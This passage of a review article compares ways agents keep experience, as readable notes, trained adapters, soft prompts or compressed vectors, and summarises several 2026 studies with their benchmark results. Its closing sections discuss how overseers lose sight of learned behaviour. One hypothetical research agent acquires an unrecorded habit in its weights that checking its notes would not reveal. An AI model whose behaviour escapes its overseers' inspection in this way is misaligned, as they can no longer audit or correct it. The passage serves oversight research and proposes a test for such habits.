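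Notes may also fail to help because the model reading them already does the task well. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a skill memory raised Claude Opus 5's success rate by 15.6 points on customer-service tasks for a shop. The same memory added only one point on airline tasks, where the model already succeeded about 90% of the time. The smallest model in the study gained nothing on one benchmark but gained 13.4 points on the shop tasks, where three larger models showed no measurable gain. A weak reader is therefore only one of several possible reasons why notes fail to transfer.

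Some content in notes seems specific to the model that wrote it. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents improved with memories from other models but did best with their own. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy with skills drawn from several models' attempts, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% with skills from one model. Attempts by weaker models produced more useful skills than attempts by stronger ones. Perhaps strong models write fewer warnings because they seldom make the mistakes those warnings would describe.

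### Experience that goes into the weights

An agent that trains on its experience can store what it learned outside its notes, in weights. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, TMEM, that does this within a single run. When its context window approaches a set limit, TMEM writes question-and-answer pairs about what has happened. Software then trains a small set of extra weights, called an *adapter*, on these pairs and clears the window. The original weights stay fixed during the run, and the agent carries no text forward.

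Two of the benchmarks test whether a model remembers details from long conversations. The scores below are all for Qwen3-4B and measure how much its answers overlap with the correct ones.

| How the agent keeps earlier conversation | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a summary in its prompt | 20.7 | 36.5 |
| Retrieves stored text | 25.7 | 29.2 |
| Trains on a summary | 24.9 | 35.4 |
| Trains on question-and-answer pairs (TMEM) | 25.7 | 41.2 |

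TMEM has the highest score on LongMemEval-S, but training on a summary did no better there than reading one. TMEM may lead because the pairs it writes resemble the test questions. Testing an agent that reads the same pairs in its prompt would help settle this, but the main tests don't include one. They also mostly measure recall and search, so they provide little evidence about judgment.

A developer could save TMEM's pairs for a person to read, but the pairs would show what the agent trained on, which may differ from what it learned. The adapter may fail to learn some pairs, and it may change the agent's answers to questions that no pair covers. Ren and colleagues also use reinforcement learning to train the agent to write pairs that lead to better results later. The reward depends only on those results, so the pairs need not stay clear to a person.

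Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, ask when an agent has learned enough from its records to stop retrieving them. Their system groups records of past attempts by skill and includes demonstrations by a stronger model. It trains an adapter on the records, then compares the trained model without retrieval to the original model with retrieval. It releases a skill's records from the searchable store only if

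trained model's score − original model's score ≥ δ, and trained model's score > α

Here δ is the required margin, which can be slightly negative, and α is a minimum score. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, three of five skills passed. The system archived 331 of 600 records, and the answer score fell only from 71.1 to 70.9. Removing nearly all the records right after training lowered the score to 66.8, so the model had not fully absorbed them.

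The experiments also allow a rough estimate of completeness, which Yang and colleagues don't calculate. All the results below use the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Version of the agent | ALFWorld success | WebQuestions answer score |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no records | 57.0% | 37.8 |
| Records only | 82.1% | 50.6 |
| Training only | 85.1% | 51.5 |
| Training and records | 90.3% | 53.7 |

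On ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, a fresh copy given the records reproduces about 75% of the improvement ((82.1 − 57.0) / (90.3 − 57.0)). On WebQuestions, it reproduces about 81%. The first row is only an approximate baseline, because those agents may have used different prompts. The records are also mostly full attempts, so a fresh copy given only short lessons might do worse.

Training alone accounts for about 84% of the ALFWorld improvement by the same calculation. The two percentages add up to far more than 100% because the records and the weights largely duplicate each other. The records can therefore be highly complete even if the agent doesn't depend on them. An overseer could delete a harmful record and find that the agent behaves as before. Yang and colleagues warn that removing records doesn't erase what the model learned from them.

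### Memories that are never text

Other designs leave the model's weights alone but store experience as numbers instead of words. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi, 2026) presents ELM, which creates a *soft prompt* for each math problem the model is given. A soft prompt is 20 lists of numbers, which need not match any words, placed before the problem in the model's input, where written advice might go. ELM creates each soft prompt in ten training steps. In each step, the model attempts the problem eight times, and software treats the most common answer as correct and adjusts the numbers to make that answer more likely.

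In ELM, the model answers each new problem twice, once without memory and once with the most similar stored memory. If the answers differ, a separate verifier model picks one. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45% without memory, 42.7% with ReasoningBank's written lessons and 51.4% with ELM.

Dorovatas and colleagues argue that written lessons preserve what a model said but lose much of what it computed. The MATH500 result is weak support for this, because in the main comparison ELM has the advantage of a verifier and ReasoningBank does not. In a separate test without a verifier, Llama still scored 45% when it used the best memories the researchers had found. Always choosing correctly between the answers with and without memory would have raised this to 55.4%. That test applied each memory to every problem instead of retrieving a similar one, but it suggests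 that much of the gain could come from choosing between two answers. The evidence for the memories themselves is better on other benchmarks. It is also better with the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose MATH500 score rose from 67% to 73.4% in the same kind of test.

An overseer can see which problem produced a soft-prompt memory and test how it changes the model's answers, but can't read the lesson in it. The researchers did little to analyze what individual memories encode. They also found that some do harm. On one benchmark, the five best memories changed some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, and the harmful changes made up about a fifth of the total.

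*Mem-W* (Zhang, Ling et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use websites and phones. A trained compressor turns each retrieved trajectory into eight lists of numbers, which go straight into the agent's input. The compressor also compresses the older steps of the current task.

On one part of Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, the agent succeeded on 20.8% of tasks with Mem-W and 16.7% with HyMEM, which combines readable strategies with numerical memories of trajectories. CoMEM, which stores experience only as numbers, also scored 16.7%, so the gap doesn't show that readability was the problem. This part of the benchmark appears to have about 100 tasks, which makes the gap only about four tasks. Mem-W's compressor also learned from the outcomes of whole tasks, while the other two systems mainly learned to imitate expert trajectories.

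Past experience also accounts for only part of Mem-W's improvement. On a set of shopping tasks, one agent succeeded 18.5% of the time without Mem-W and 48.5% with it. With memories of the current task but not of earlier ones, it still succeeded 43.0% of the time. A person can still read the original trajectories, but they don't show which details the compressor passed on to the agent.

### The same experience as notes and as training

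To learn whether text or weights hold experience better, researchers need to put the same experience into both. Such comparisons disagree. Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Memento No More*, had people watch an agent and write hints about its mistakes. A copy of the model with the hints in its prompt acted as teacher, and the researchers trained a student to produce the same outputs, usually without seeing the hints. If θ₁ is the teacher's weights and θ₂ the student's, the aim is

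policy with θ₂(action | situation) ≈ policy with θ₁(action | situation, hints)

If training worked perfectly, the student would behave exactly like the original model with the hints, so the hints would fully describe what changed. But after three rounds, the student made fewer mistakes on a set of data-lookup tasks than an agent with all the hints in its prompt. It even did slightly better than agents that saw only the hints for the task at hand. One explanation is that a long prompt distracts the model. The student also seems to have learned from more advice, because later rounds added hints about particular mistakes that remained after the first.

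Wu and colleagues cite contrary research, including GEPA, which rewrites an agent's prompt, and a 2025 study by Lampinen and colleagues on how well models generalise. They suspect that the results conflict because a trajectory contains several kinds of experience, so they split their phone agents' trajectories into four kinds of experience and tested each as notes and as training data on the same new tasks. The table shows averages for three models on MobileGym, a simulated phone.

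| Kind of experience | Example | Better route | Difference in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locators | Where the "City management" button is | Training | 4.9 points |
| Procedures | Which step usually follows the choice of a city | Notes | 4.2 points |
| State facts | What must be filled in before "Submit answer" works | Notes | 4.1 points |
| Lessons | Which button to press on a screen instead of the one that failed | Training | 1.5 points |

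The result for lessons is the least certain, with an interval that includes zero in half of the tests. These lessons are also much narrower than those ReasoningBank or ACE produce. Each corrects one action on one screen, and software extracts it by fixed rules, so the result may not apply to broader advice about what to try or distrust.

Two properties largely explain the pattern. *Recurrence* is how often an item comes up in unrelated tasks, and *state dependence* is how much its usefulness depends on the current screen matching the original one. The researchers fitted a simple rule:

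score = 11.29 × recurrence − 5.73 × state dependence − 1.28

A positive score favours training and a negative one favours notes. Locators score about 2.5 because a button stays in the same place and many tasks need it. Procedures score about −4.5 because they rarely recur outside one family of tasks. The researchers tested the rule on each family of models after refitting it without that family, and it predicted the better route in all 24 cases.

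Using the predicted route for each kind of experience, either notes or training, also worked better on average than using one route for everything. One model's success rate was 21.6% without stored experience, 29.6% when all experience was written as notes, 28.6% when all of it was used for training, and 34.8% with the mixture. Retrieving or training on whole trajectories helped very little. These findings support the explanation for the conflicting results, but all the models were small and the tasks involved only phone apps.

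Part of the benefit of training came from practice. Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on its own procedures raised success by 0.9 points, and training it on its own successes at tasks it could already do raised it by 0.6. Training it on another model family's procedures lowered success by 7.5 points, although the same procedures raised it by 3.6 points when given to the model as notes. The gain from practice is small, but it is perhaps the closest thing in these results to tacit knowledge, because the model improved without learning anything new that it could have written down.

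### When an agent has notes and changed weights

In an agent that uses both routes, training also changes how much the notes affect its actions. Wu and colleagues replayed individual steps with and without a retrieved note. Before training, the note changed the agent's action 42% of the time. After the agent had trained on the same items, this fell to 22% for procedures, 16% for locators and 15% for lessons. The notes were no less accurate, but the agent needed them less.

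Updating a note may then not change how the agent acts. In another test, the researchers trained agents on one version of some apps and gave them notes from a newer version. Where the two versions called for different actions, the agents followed the note 52% of the time for items that seldom recur and 43% of the time for items that recur often. For the frequent items, they followed neither the note nor their training 36% of the time. Agents with outdated training and current notes scored 2.7 to 12.7 points lower than agents with only the notes.

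Suppose the research agent's developers also train it each month on its successful runs. Its notes correctly recommend a learning rate of 0.0003, and the agent follows them. But few of the successful runs began badly and recovered, so the agent learns to abandon any run whose error climbs early. No note records this habit, so an overseer who checks them all will find nothing wrong.

The developers could look for such habits by giving the same decisions to the original and trained models, each with and without the notes. If only the trained model abandons these runs, with or without the notes, the habit is in the weights and the notes don't account for it. The comparison should cover what the agents choose as well as how often they succeed. Developers who replace the weights each month need to keep the original ones to make this comparison.
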